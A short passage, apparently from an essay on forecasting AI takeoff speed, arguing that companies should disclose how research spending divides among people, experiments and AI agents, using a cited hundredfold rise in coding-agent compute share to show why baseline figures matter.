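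Companies could narrow the uncertainty about takeoff speed by publishing how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used by coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how large that share is. A hundredfold rise from 0.1% to 10% would matter far less to the speed of takeoff than one from 0.5% to 50%.
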